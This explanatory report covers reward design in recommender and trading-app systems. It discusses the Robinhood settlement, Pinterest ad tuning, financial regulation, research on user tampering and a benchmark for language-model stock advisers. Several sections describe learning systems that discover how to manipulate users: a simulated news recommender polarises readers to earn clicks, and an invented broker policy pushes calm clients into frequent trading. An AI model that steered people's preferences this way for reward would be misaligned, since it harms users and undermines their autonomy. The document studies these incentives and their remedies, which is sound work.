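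Massachusetts brought its complaint in 2020 and expanded it in 2021. The complaint relied partly on a state rule that imposes a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty to the customer on brokers who give investment advice. Robinhood replied that its customers direct their own investments and that it makes no recommendations. It also sued to overturn the rule, and a lower court agreed that the state had exceeded its powers. The state's highest court reversed that decision in August 2023 and upheld the rule but, as Wendlandt notes, did not decide whether Robinhood's lists and notifications were recommendations.

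The case ended in a settlement, so no court has answered that question for Robinhood. The fine was $7.5 million, according to the state's announcement, *Robinhood Agrees to Pay $7.5 Million Fine, Make Sweeping Changes to Gamification* (2024), and also covered a data breach. Robinhood had already dropped the confetti and the scratch card in spring 2021 and the notifications about lists by January 2022. FX News Group's *Robinhood agrees to pay $7.5M fine to settle with Massachusetts securities regulator* reports that, for customers in Massachusetts, the company agreed not to bring back notifications that promote particular lists, features that imitate games of chance, or celebrations tied to how often people trade. Robinhood also had to add disclosures to its lists and pay an independent consultant to review its remaining features.

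Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the facts about its app's features. The order faults the company for supervising those features poorly. In a statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges*, Robinhood stressed that the order doesn't find that the features themselves broke the rules or harmed customers' decisions. The settlement bans specific designs, so a learning system rewarded for trades could comply with every ban and still search for other designs with the same effect.

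### One advertising system, several rewards

The best evidence on how a reward changes a deployed system comes from advertising. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, tested one system with several rewards on live traffic at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Pinterest gives each advertisement a score:

score = expected revenue + Σ wᵢ · p(actionᵢ)

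Here p(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of a user's action, such as a click or a purchase, and wᵢ is the weight that Pinterest gives that action. An advertisement must also reach a minimum expected revenue. Staff previously set the weights and the minimum by hand, with the same values for everyone. The new policy chooses among 1,000 combinations for each request, using the user's profile, past activity and the time of day.

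To collect training data, the engineers applied random combinations to no more than 0.5 per cent of requests. They then trained the policy with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

φ ← φ + η · (1/B) · Σ rᵢ · ∇log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The policy's parameters are φ, the step size is η, and each batch contains B logged requests. For each request, sᵢ is the user's record, aᵢ is the combination Pinterest used, and rᵢ is the reward. The gradient ∇log π points in the direction that makes the logged combination more likely, and a higher reward produces a larger step in that direction.

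The log contains all combinations about equally often, so a sufficiently flexible policy ends up assigning each one a probability proportional to its average reward. If three combinations had average rewards of 1, 2 and 5, their probabilities would approach 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8. When the system serves real users, it picks the combination with the highest probability.

Yang and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the system is closer to a contextual bandit than to full reinforcement learning. This setting removes the incentive to change users now in order to earn more from them later. The next section discusses that incentive.

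The comparison covers three rewards. The first, a mixed reward, combines expected revenue with clicks, clicks lasting more than 30 seconds ("long clicks") and purchases or sign-ups, in proportions that depend on what the advertiser is paying for. The second is expected revenue alone. The third adds clicks and long clicks to revenue, with the same weights for every advertiser. All changes are relative to the hand-set weights.

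| Reward | Revenue | Clicks per display | Clicks over 30 seconds | Purchases and sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
| Revenue alone | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue and clicks | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |

The system's results roughly matched what each reward emphasised. When the reward was revenue alone, revenue rose slightly and every measure of engagement fell. When clicks had extra weight, people clicked more but bought less, and revenue fell.

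The gain in revenue may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues report no significance tests for this comparison, but in their main results they mark the mixed reward's 0.16 per cent fall in revenue as insignificant, and the 0.23 per cent rise is not much larger. Moving from the mixed reward to revenue alone changed revenue by only 0.4 percentage points but clicks by more than 10.

The rewards also use the platform's predictions of revenue and clicks instead of actual income. If those predictions are too optimistic about one kind of advertisement, the policy learns to favour it, and the mistake will not show up in the reward.

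Some advertisers pay for each display, whether or not anyone clicks. For their campaigns, the reward with extra clicks raised clicks by 16 per cent but cut revenue by 1.4 per cent and displays by 2.4 per cent. When the engineers made revenue the main reward for those campaigns, both losses turned into small gains, but nearly all of the increase in clicks disappeared.

### How much weight the client would need

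A broker could mix rewards in the same way by adding the client's expected gain, multiplied by a weight w, to its own income. The difficulty is choosing w. In the example with $10,000, suppose the index fund is expected to earn the client $500 in a year. The broker's own fund holds the same shares but charges $60, which leaves her $440, and cash earns her $100. The scores are:

cash: 200 + 100w

own fund: 60 + 440w

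index fund: 0.40 + 500w

The system recommends cash if w is below about 0.41, the broker's own fund from there up to about 0.99, and the index fund only above that. At w = 1, which sounds fair because a dollar for the client counts as much as a dollar for the firm, the index fund scores just 40 cents higher than the broker's fund. A fee only moves money from the client to the firm, so overcharging barely changes the reward when both are weighted equally.

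A broker that wanted reliable advice would base the reward only on the client's result after fees, leaving out its own income. It would still face the problem, described in earlier sections, that the client's expected gain is hard to estimate. If the reward also included the firm's income, which is known exactly, the noise in the client's part could easily hide the harm done by the firm's part.

### Clicks and what people say they want

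Pinterest's reward uses clicks and purchases as a proxy for value to the user. Other platforms have found that such proxies can fail. Gamba and colleagues report that YouTube changed its main target from clicks to watch time around 2012. One reason was that clicks rewarded misleading titles and images, while people tended to finish videos they found worthwhile. Another was that longer viewing brings in more advertising revenue. Both explanations may be true, and researchers still disagree about whether watch time measures satisfaction.

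In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this more directly by asking Twitter users about their preferences. They compared the posts Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for each person with the newest posts from the accounts that person followed. The ranking favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and hostile material, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

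A trading app could run a similar comparison by asking customers, some weeks after a notification, whether they were glad they got it. If notifications raised trading but most customers wished they hadn't received them, the broker would know that trades were a poor measure of what its customers wanted. Stated preferences also have weaknesses as a reward, especially when clients judge advice before they know its outcome, as a later section discusses.

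### The SEC's proposal on predictive analytics

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule that would have applied to rewards of this kind. It covered any technology that brokers or advisers used to predict, guide or direct investors' behaviour. It also covered design features and notifications, whether or not they counted as recommendations. A firm would have had to check whether the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's and, if it did, remove the conflict or neutralise its effect rather than just disclose it to customers.

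Brokers, advisers and some SEC commissioners objected that the definition was broad enough to include a spreadsheet or a simple retirement calculator, that firms already had duties to deal with conflicts of interest, and that American securities law normally relies on disclosure. They also warned that the cost of checking every tool would discourage firms from offering useful ones.

The objection about breadth was strong. A calculator that projects a client's savings has little in common with a system that tries thousands of notifications to see which produces the most trades. But the SEC could have narrowed the rule to systems that learn from customers' behaviour and whose reward includes the firm's income or customers' activity. Instead, it withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with several others, and said it did not intend to issue a final version. Gamba and colleagues count SEC rulemaking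 among the formal channels for challenging how automated services work, and the withdrawal ended one such challenge.

### The rules that remain

In the **United States**, brokers remain subject to Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019. A broker that recommends an investment or strategy to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest and must not put its own interests first. Wendlandt divides the regulation into four parts: the broker must disclose material facts, including conflicts of interest; take reasonable care that the recommendation suits the customer; have written policies that deal with conflicts; and have procedures to ensure that it complies with the whole regulation. Investment advisers owe a broader fiduciary duty, which Massachusetts extends to brokers who give advice.

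These duties apply only if there is a recommendation, so Robinhood's argument about self-directed customers matters. A list of popular shares that everyone sees is a borderline case. A policy that uses one customer's record to pick a share for her next notification is much more clearly making a recommendation. However, a policy could still increase trading without naming any investment, for example by choosing when to send a customer a general message about the market or how many points to offer.

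The main law in the **European Union** is the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II). It requires firms to act in their clients' best interests and to check, before giving personal advice, that the advice suits the client's knowledge, finances, objectives and tolerance for risk. The EU has also banned payments for order flow from retail customers. Member states could exempt existing arrangements for domestic clients until 30 June 2026, but the ban now applies throughout the EU. This removes one of the incentives in the table of brokers' income, but a firm can still earn more through trading commissions, its own funds or clients' cash.

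The United Kingdom's Consumer Duty is the rule that fits app design most closely. In force since July 2023 for products on sale, it requires firms to act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and support customers' financial objectives. The FCA expects firms to avoid "designing features which exploit the behavioural biases of consumers", as Gathergood and colleagues note. The duty doesn't depend on a firm making a recommendation, so it can apply to confetti, prize draws and the timing of notifications. Firms must also test whether the products they design meet the needs of the intended customers.

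Finance Magnates' *FCA's Review Exposes Concerns over Push Notifications and Prize Draws* reports that all the trading app operators in an FCA review accepted that they needed to take care with such features, but some lacked adequate ways to check that customers understood high-risk investments. The FCA has said it will keep trading apps under review.

A learning system would make that review harder in one respect, because different customers would see different features and the policy might change every week. A regulator examining screenshots could easily miss a pattern that affected only inexperienced customers. The regulator would learn more from the reward formula, the log of what the system showed each customer, and a comparison of trading and losses between customers who received prompts and a randomly chosen group that did not.

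## Simulated recommenders that change what users want

The trading-app experiments measured what people did while an app showed them a notification or offered them a prize draw. Over months, recommendations might also change what people want, which researchers call an induced preference shift. For example, someone who sees a list of volatile shares every morning may come to enjoy trading them.

Such a shift can happen by accident, but a reinforcement learning system that plans ahead could also learn to cause it, because some users bring in more reward than others. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering and demonstrate it in a simulation of political news.

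### How a recommendation reaches later rewards

Kasirzadeh and Evans draw a causal influence diagram to find where the incentive comes from. Its arrows show which quantities affect which. Squares stand for the system's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards.

The simplest diagram contains only recommendations A, the platform's records S and rewards R. A recommendation changes the next record, for example by adding a click, and the click earns a reward. But as the example of Alice and Bob in the first section showed, the record leaves out the users' opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a circle for these hidden opinions, written H here. Opinions affect clicks, and recommendations affect later opinions, so there is a second route to the reward:

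Aₜ → Hₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁

Today's article changes the reader's opinions, her new opinions affect whether she clicks on the next article, and that click earns a reward.

A system has an instrumental control incentive over any quantity on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Here, that includes the reader's opinions. The diagram shows only that tampering is possible. A system can learn to tamper only if some achievable change in opinions raises the total reward and training finds that change.

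Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits user tampering if its policy differs, in at least one state, from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. This definition covers more than manipulation, because it includes any policy shaped by the influence of recommendations on opinions, whether or not that influence is harmful. For example, a system that stopped recommending alarming articles because they put readers off the news would meet it.

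Researchers had already proposed remedies for a similar problem, in which a system interferes with its own reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans explain that most of these remedies require users' hidden preferences to have no effect on the records, so they don't work for recommenders. A recommender depends on that effect because it learns what people like from their clicks.

### Five simulated readers

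In the simulation, the system makes 30 recommendations to each reader. Each recommendation is an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and a click earns the system a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.999, so later clicks count almost as much as earlier ones. The state records how many articles from each source the system has recommended and how many the reader has clicked, and the system has to infer the reader's politics from those counts.

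| Reader | Chance of clicking a left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing or right-wing reader sees an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking on her own side's articles by a random factor p, which is above 1 on average. The chance can't rise above 0.75.

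Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning to train a system on these five readers, then ran the finished policy 10,000 times with each. With left-wing readers, the policy spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles. Few readers clicked on these, but being shown them strengthened the readers' preference for left-wing articles, which filled most of the second half. The policy did the reverse with right-wing readers. It showed centrist articles to the centrist, whose preferences never change in this simulation. The same pattern appeared with readers outside the training population, and each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the system.

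The simulated readers made this outcome likely. If the system already knows the strong-left reader's politics, showing her thirty left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Replacing the first with a right-wing article loses 0.3 of a click but multiplies her chance of clicking on each of the other 29 by p. By this calculation, tampering increases total clicks when p exceeds about 1.026. If p were 1.05, twelve right-wing articles followed by eighteen left-wing ones would get about 14.1 clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose ordinary Q-learning because it provably converges towards the best policy, so with enough training the system was bound to learn to tamper if doing so increased clicks.

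The simulated readers also never get annoyed and leave, and no article makes them more moderate. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the effect loosely on research by Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. But a person can become more polarised without clicking on more articles. The simulation therefore shows that a standard algorithm can discover and use such an effect without being instructed to, but not that real readers respond this way.

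A simpler baseline policy recommends articles at random for the first third of the session, then sticks to whichever source has had the highest click rate. It collected about as much reward as the trained policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the system learned to polarise readers even though a much less harmful policy would have done almost as well. The result also means that forbidding tampering would have reduced the platform's reward only slightly here. The baseline is not completely harmless, since about three of its ten random articles come from the opposing side.

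### An invented client who starts to trade

The same mechanism could operate in a trading app. In an invented example, a client is either calm or active each month, and the system recommends either an index fund or volatile shares.

| Client this month | Recommendation | Average trades | Client next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Index fund | 1 | Calm |
| Calm | Volatile shares | 0.5 | Active with probability 0.3, otherwise calm |
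| Active | Volatile shares | 4 | Active with probability 0.9, otherwise calm |

The reward is the number of trades, and the system always shows active clients volatile shares. At a discount factor of 0, it shows a calm client the index fund, because the fund leads to 1 trade and volatile shares lead to 0.5.

At a discount factor of 0.9, showing her the index fund every month is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the system shows her volatile shares instead, the value C of a calm client and the value A of an active one satisfy

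C = 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.7C + 0.3A)

A = 4 + 0.9 × (0.9A + 0.1C)

The solution is C ≈ 25.5 and A ≈ 33.2. The system therefore shows volatile shares to calm clients, although they trade less in response at first. In the long run, such a client is active in three months out of four and makes about 3.1 trades a month instead of 1.

This result holds even for a fairly impatient system or a client who is not easily influenced. With these probabilities, the system chooses volatile shares at any discount factor above 0.37. At a discount factor of 0.9, it still does so as long as a calm client's monthly chance of becoming active is above about 3.5 per cent. A small chance is enough because an active client stays active for ten months on average.

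A robo-adviser that later estimated this client's risk aversion from her trades would treat the change as her own preference.

### Short horizons

The simplest remedy is a discount factor of 0, which Pinterest's advertising policy uses. It works for the calm client, but a short horizon can also cause harm, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

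They describe how a shorter horizon reduces influence. If changing someone's preferences takes six steps, a system trained to look three steps ahead can't learn to do it. Influence also lowers reward at first, and a short-sighted system has less time to make up the loss. In one of their examples, a user called Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him the first one loses 100 units of reward, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one earns 100. Influencing him is worthwhile only if the system looks at least three steps ahead. For the calm client, looking two months ahead is enough. Without discounting, showing volatile shares first brings 0.5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.4 trades over two months, compared with 2 from the index fund.

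However, a system with a short horizon also ignores the later harm its influence does. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users trust later recommendations less, so a system that counts only today's clicks will always choose it. The investment example would involve a similar trade-off if active clients closed their accounts instead of calming down. At a discount factor of 0.9, the system would go back to the index fund if more than about 26 per cent of active clients left each month. At a discount factor of 0, it would ignore the departures and might keep using a recommendation that drove clients away.

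Nor does a discount factor of 0 guarantee that a system behaves as if only the next reward mattered. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a small game in which a system either cooperates or defects at each step. Its reward also depends on its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
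|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the immediate reward but lowers the next one by 1. A system that maximises only the immediate reward should defect, and systems trained with REINFORCE at a discount factor of 0 almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once. At regular intervals, a program replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters the new copies' training settings. Many systems now learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each copy still had a discount factor of 0, but those that happened to cooperate had created better conditions for themselves by the time the program compared scores, so the program kept them.

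Even without that outer selection, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, because consecutive choices were correlated. When a system usually repeats its last choice, its data mostly consist of defecting after a defection, which earns −0.5, and cooperating after a cooperation, which earns 0. It can therefore estimate the value of cooperating as equal to or higher than that of defecting.

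Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the same process could undo a broker's precaution of setting the discount factor to 0. Suppose a broker trains twenty versions of its app this way, gives each its own group of calm clients, and compares them after a year. One version happens to show everyone volatile shares. By the probabilities in the investment example, its clients make about 31 trades each, while clients who see only the index fund make 12. The broker then copies the version with the most trades. Engineers who compared the versions by hand and kept the one with the most trades would have the same effect as the program.

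Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each copy to a different environment at every step. The broker would move its versions between groups of clients each month. A version that showed clients volatile shares would then lose trades itself, while other versions would benefit from the clients it had made active. In the small game, context swapping reduced cooperation almost to its original level, but cooperation still reached 20 per cent with only ten copies and replacement after every step.

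Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, where users become more interested in whatever topic the system shows them and satisfied users visit more often. Some drift in interests is therefore unavoidable, but population-based training made it faster and larger.

### A penalty on changed preferences

Another approach lets the system plan ahead but penalises it for changing users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, first estimate how a new policy would change users before anyone deploys it. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences, and a fixed formula turns those preferences into predicted choices. Designers can then run the network on a series of simulated recommendations to predict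 how preferences would develop under the new policy.

The designers then need to decide which changes to discourage. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a bad change. They pick some "safe" preferences as benchmarks and score the user's choices by those as well:

reward = engagement by current preferences + ν₁ · engagement by initial preferences + ν₂ · engagement by natural preferences

Here ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. Natural preferences are meant to be those the user would have developed with access to all the content and no system selecting it. Nobody can observe these preferences, so Carroll and colleagues instead use the preferences that users would develop under random recommendations.

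They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences can drift towards two regions where people choose more predictably. Predictable users are easier to please, so a system has a reason to push people there. The table gives the average total scores over ten steps, with equal weights on the three measures:

| Engagement judged by | Short-sighted system | Planning system | Planning system with penalty |
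|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The planning system got the most engagement when measured by users' preferences at the time, but its recommendations had negative value when measured by their initial preferences. Even the short-sighted system shifted users' preferences somewhat. The penalty largely prevented the shift, but it reduced ordinary engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might disagree. The penalised system's better scores on the other two measures are unsurprising, since training rewarded it for exactly those scores.

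The researchers obtained these results with perfect knowledge of how preferences change. When they used the learned network to train and evaluate systems instead, the penalised system still scored higher. But the network gave the unpenalised system a combined score of 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A platform relying on such an estimate could seriously underestimate the harm.

Choosing the weights is also difficult. Suppose the broker in the investment example adds a single benchmark, the client's initial preferences. A calm client would make only 0.5 trades a month in response to volatile shares, worth 5 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. With a weight of w on the benchmark, volatile shares score 25.5 + 5w and the index fund 10 + 10w. At equal weights (w = 1), the totals are 30.5 and 20, so the system still steers her towards active trading. The broker would need a weight above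 3.1 to prevent this, and could find that threshold only with good estimates of every number in the example.

Random recommendations are a poor benchmark here too. An app that chose between the two options at random would show volatile shares to a calm client half the time, giving her a 15 per cent chance each month of becoming active. Part of the harm would then count as natural change and escape the penalty.

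### Leaving preferences out of the calculation

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) removes the system's incentive to change users' preferences by cutting the arrow from recommendations to preferences in the causal diagram used for training. The system still chooses the recommendation with the highest expected total reward, but it calculates that total as if the user's preferences would follow a default course whatever it recommended.

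Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot fetching an ice cream. The long way round earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts, while the short way earns 10 but is blocked by a person. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A system with a path-specific objective evaluates every plan as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for another reason, the system takes the short way.

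For the calm client, the simplest default is that she stays calm. Volatile shares then bring 0.5 trades a month, worth 5 in total at a discount factor of 0.9, and the index fund is worth 10. The system therefore shows her the index fund, and nobody has to choose a penalty weight. But as the ice-cream example also shows, the method only removes the incentive to make clients active, and the system can still gain by encouraging those who already are. If a friend's tip or a market boom makes the client active, the system starts from her new state and shows her volatile shares, because they bring 4 trades a month.

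The method is meant for what Farquhar and colleagues call delicate states, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. Their examples include political beliefs and the market price of an asset, which may be illegal to move deliberately. A broker might therefore also leave its effect on share prices out of the calculation.

Designers have to estimate the default course, and experiments alone can't do this beyond a single step, because no broker can run a trial in which a recommendation changes what a client owns but not what she wants. Designers therefore need a simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest assuming that preferences stay fixed, writing a rule for how they usually develop, or simulating them under a trusted policy.

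They tested all three versions on the news simulation in which context swapping had failed. Each version slowed the drift in users' interests, lost little accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time. When they reran context swapping, it slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommendations more accurate and users became more interested in whatever they saw.

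None of the three path-specific versions stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. Removing the incentive makes users safe only if ordinary recommendations are unlikely to harm them by accident, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. This condition may not hold for investors. If showing volatile shares turns 30 per cent of calm clients into active traders, it will do so whether or not the system has an incentive to cause that change. A broker would therefore have to limit how often it showed such shares, as well as remove the incentive.

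### When a changed preference is an improvement

All these remedies risk blocking changes that are good for people. Suppose a client who trades often takes a course on the costs of trading and comes to prefer an index fund. The course made her recommendations worse as judged by her initial preferences, so a penalty based on those preferences would discourage it.

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight ways to decide whose preferences should count when a person changes. They find a weakness in each:

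| What a system could maximise | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the preferences held then | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction by the final preferences | Ignores earlier objections to the change |
| Satisfaction by the initial preferences | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Satisfaction by the preferences people would have had without the system | Gives no credit for improving on those |
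| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often leaves nothing useful to do |
| Immediate satisfaction only | Still allows clickbait |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose that set |
| An efficient policy that every version of the person prefers to having no system | One version can block almost everything |

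The second row covers approval given after the event, which developers also use to train many language models (see the next section). By that standard, a broker could turn a calm client into an enthusiastic trader and then cite her enthusiasm as proof of good service.

The last row, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is very strict but separates the two investment cases fairly well. An active client who signs up for the course wants it beforehand and will probably be glad of it afterwards. A calm client would probably refuse if the app offered to make her trade three times as often, even if she later came to enjoy it. The rule works less well for people who most need the course but would never choose it.

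Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that schools and public-health campaigns deliberately change what people want, for example by teaching self-control or discouraging smoking. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, a person's sense of identity, and values. These distinctions are helpful for investors, whose wish to trade today may conflict with their goal of retiring at 65. A course in self-control can weaken that wish, while a trading app can strengthen it. Kanwal and Tran want changes in preferences to be coherent, grounded in evidence and endorsed on reflection, among other conditions. These are reasonable aims, but a platform must decide how to measure them before it can put them into a reward function.

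Changes in what users want are somewhat easier to judge in investing than in news, because financial results provide some outside evidence. If the course leads clients to trade less and keep more of their returns after costs, that counts in its favour whatever they thought of it beforehand. Financial results help less when the change is in a client's attitude to risk. If an app gradually persuades a cautious saver to hold more shares, she will probably end up with more money on average but a higher chance of a large loss. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether we judge it by her earlier or her later attitude to risk.

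### What is known about real people

All the tests of user tampering and its remedies described here used simulated people. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice.

Psychology gives some reason to expect that recommenders can change what users want. According to the research that Kanwal and Tran review, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. People also tend to persist too long with a failing project once they have put money into it. Both findings suggest that new investors may be especially open to influence. But neither shows that a recommender can exploit these tendencies, or that the effects last for months.

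Users may also resist this influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys in which people report choosing content strategically when dealing with recommendations, and the psychological theory of hedonic adaptation, by which people drift back to their original opinions after a temporary change. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model users who notice the influence and consume less. In the model, these users can prevent or limit unwanted changes in their opinions and still benefit from the platform. An investor could do something similar by muting notifications.

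Resisting in this way protects the people who do it, but it may not remove the system's incentive. In the investment example, even if every active client calmed down after a single month, showing volatile shares to a calm client would still be worth 12.4, compared with 10. The incentive would disappear only if large numbers of clients ignored the recommendations or left.

Experiments on real platforms mostly measure behaviour, which can change without any change in preferences, as the Twitter study in the previous section showed. The trading-app experiments can't show whether people want to trade more once the prompts stop.

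A broker could test for a lasting change by switching off its prompts for a randomly chosen group of clients and keeping them on for another. After six months, it would show both groups the same plain app and compare their trading. A difference that disappeared once the prompts stopped would mean they had affected behaviour only while they were running, but one that continued for months would mean they had probably changed habits or preferences too. If the number of trades a month had a standard deviation of 5 between clients, the broker would need about 9,800 clients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a lasting difference of 0.2 trades a month.

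## Language-model advisers trained on investors' choices and approval

A language model that gives investment advice influences clients through its wording as well as the investments it names. It can make a volatile share sound safe, or agree with a client who is about to make an expensive mistake. Developers who want to train such a model have plentiful data on what clients bought and whether they liked the answer.

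### Four ways to score a stock adviser

Researchers built *Conv-FinRe*, the test set mentioned in the first section, to separate what clients choose from what suits them. It is used to test finished models, not to train them. Ten people filled in a questionnaire and then each made 23 practice decisions about investing in ten large American companies, using real prices from 30 trading days in August and September 2025. The researchers turned these records into written conversations in which three imaginary advisers make suggestions before the client chooses. A language model reads the conversation so far and the past week's prices, then ranks the ten shares.

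The researchers then compare the model's ranking with four references. The first is the share the client actually bought. The others rank all ten shares by the client's estimated utility, by recent return, and by low risk. The utility of a share is

U = r − λ · v − γ · d

where r, v and d are its average return, its variance and its largest fall from a peak over the previous seven days. Each is measured in standard deviations from the average of the ten shares. The client's dislike of volatility is λ, and her dislike of large falls is γ.

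The researchers infer both from her choices, assuming that she picks share s with probability

P(s) = exp(U(s)) / Σ exp(U(k))

where the sum runs over all ten shares. They look for the λ and γ that make her 23 choices most likely, with a penalty on large values.

For example, suppose a client chooses between two shares. The first scores 1 for return, 1.5 for variance and 1 for its largest fall, and the second scores 0, −0.5 and −0.5. A client with λ and γ both at 0 would pick the first share 73 per cent of the time, while a client with both at 0.5 would pick it 32 per cent of the time, so the estimates of λ and γ rise each time a client picks the second share.

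### A standard inferred from the choices it should correct

This method judges whether a client's choices are poor using a standard built from those same choices. If a nervous client bought only Procter & Gamble all month, the formula would treat the nervousness as a lasting preference. The formula also uses all 23 choices at once, so the researchers judge a model's first recommendation partly by what the client did weeks later.

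To check the estimates, financial experts wrote a short description of each participant's attitude to risk, and participants rated the accuracy of their own descriptions at 7.8 out of 9 on average. People often accept general descriptions of themselves as accurate, so a stronger test would also have asked them to rate another participant's description.

The formula also gives return a weight of 1 for everyone, so it assumes that, between two equally risky shares, any client is 2.7 times as likely to buy the one whose recent return was one standard deviation higher. Someone who buys Amazon shares because she shops there does not fit this assumption. If her choices contain little information about risk, the penalty pulls λ and γ towards 0, and her "utility" becomes last week's return.

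Last week's return is a poor guide to future returns. For a share with a daily volatility of 1.5 per cent, the average daily return over seven days has a standard error of almost 0.6 percentage points, far larger than any plausible difference in expected daily returns. None of the four references uses the shares' later returns, so a model could do well on all of them and still lose the client money.

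### Matching utility and matching the client

The table shows the results for seven language models. The utility score is a version of nDCG, the ranking measure used with the bank's records, that uses utility in place of purchases. The last three columns give Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Model | Utility score | Client's purchase ranked first | τ with utility | τ with recent return | τ with low risk |
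|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.97 | 36% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 42% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 29% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.94 | 30% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.92 | 37% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 | 50% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 0.92 | 54% | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Random ranking | 0.73 | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

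Llama-3.3 matched the utility ranking best but was only average at predicting purchases. XuanYuan3, tuned on financial text, predicted purchases best but matched the utility ranking least well. The researchers describe this as a tension between good decisions and faithful imitation. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the utility ranking no better than XuanYuan3 and predicted purchases much less well, so the trade-off is not strict.

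The utility scores also look higher than they should, because a random ranking scores 0.73. Scores of 0.92 and 0.97 are about 70 and 89 per cent of the way from random to perfect. The formula should give a random ranking an average score of zero, since the standardised utilities of the ten shares add up to zero. The researchers presumably shifted the utilities upwards before scoring, which narrows the gaps between the models' scores.

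Every model's recommendations agree almost equally with the utility ranking and the recent-return ranking, with a gap of at most 0.03. The researchers attribute this to a month in which rising shares dominated both rankings, but it is likely in any month because the utility formula also uses recent returns. The test therefore can't distinguish a careful adviser from one that simply picks shares that rose last week. A model can also raise its score by copying one of the three imaginary advisers, whose suggestions are based on the utility ranking.

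The researchers also compared results with and without the earlier conversation. Including it improved the utility rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3, mostly in the first ten steps, and made little difference to GPT-4o and Llama-3.3. It worsened the rankings of Qwen2.5 and XuanYuan3. The researchers conclude that these two models copied the clients' noisy behaviour. This is plausible, but the only baseline is a random ranking. A simple rule that puts the client's previous purchase first might predict the next one as well as XuanYuan3 does.

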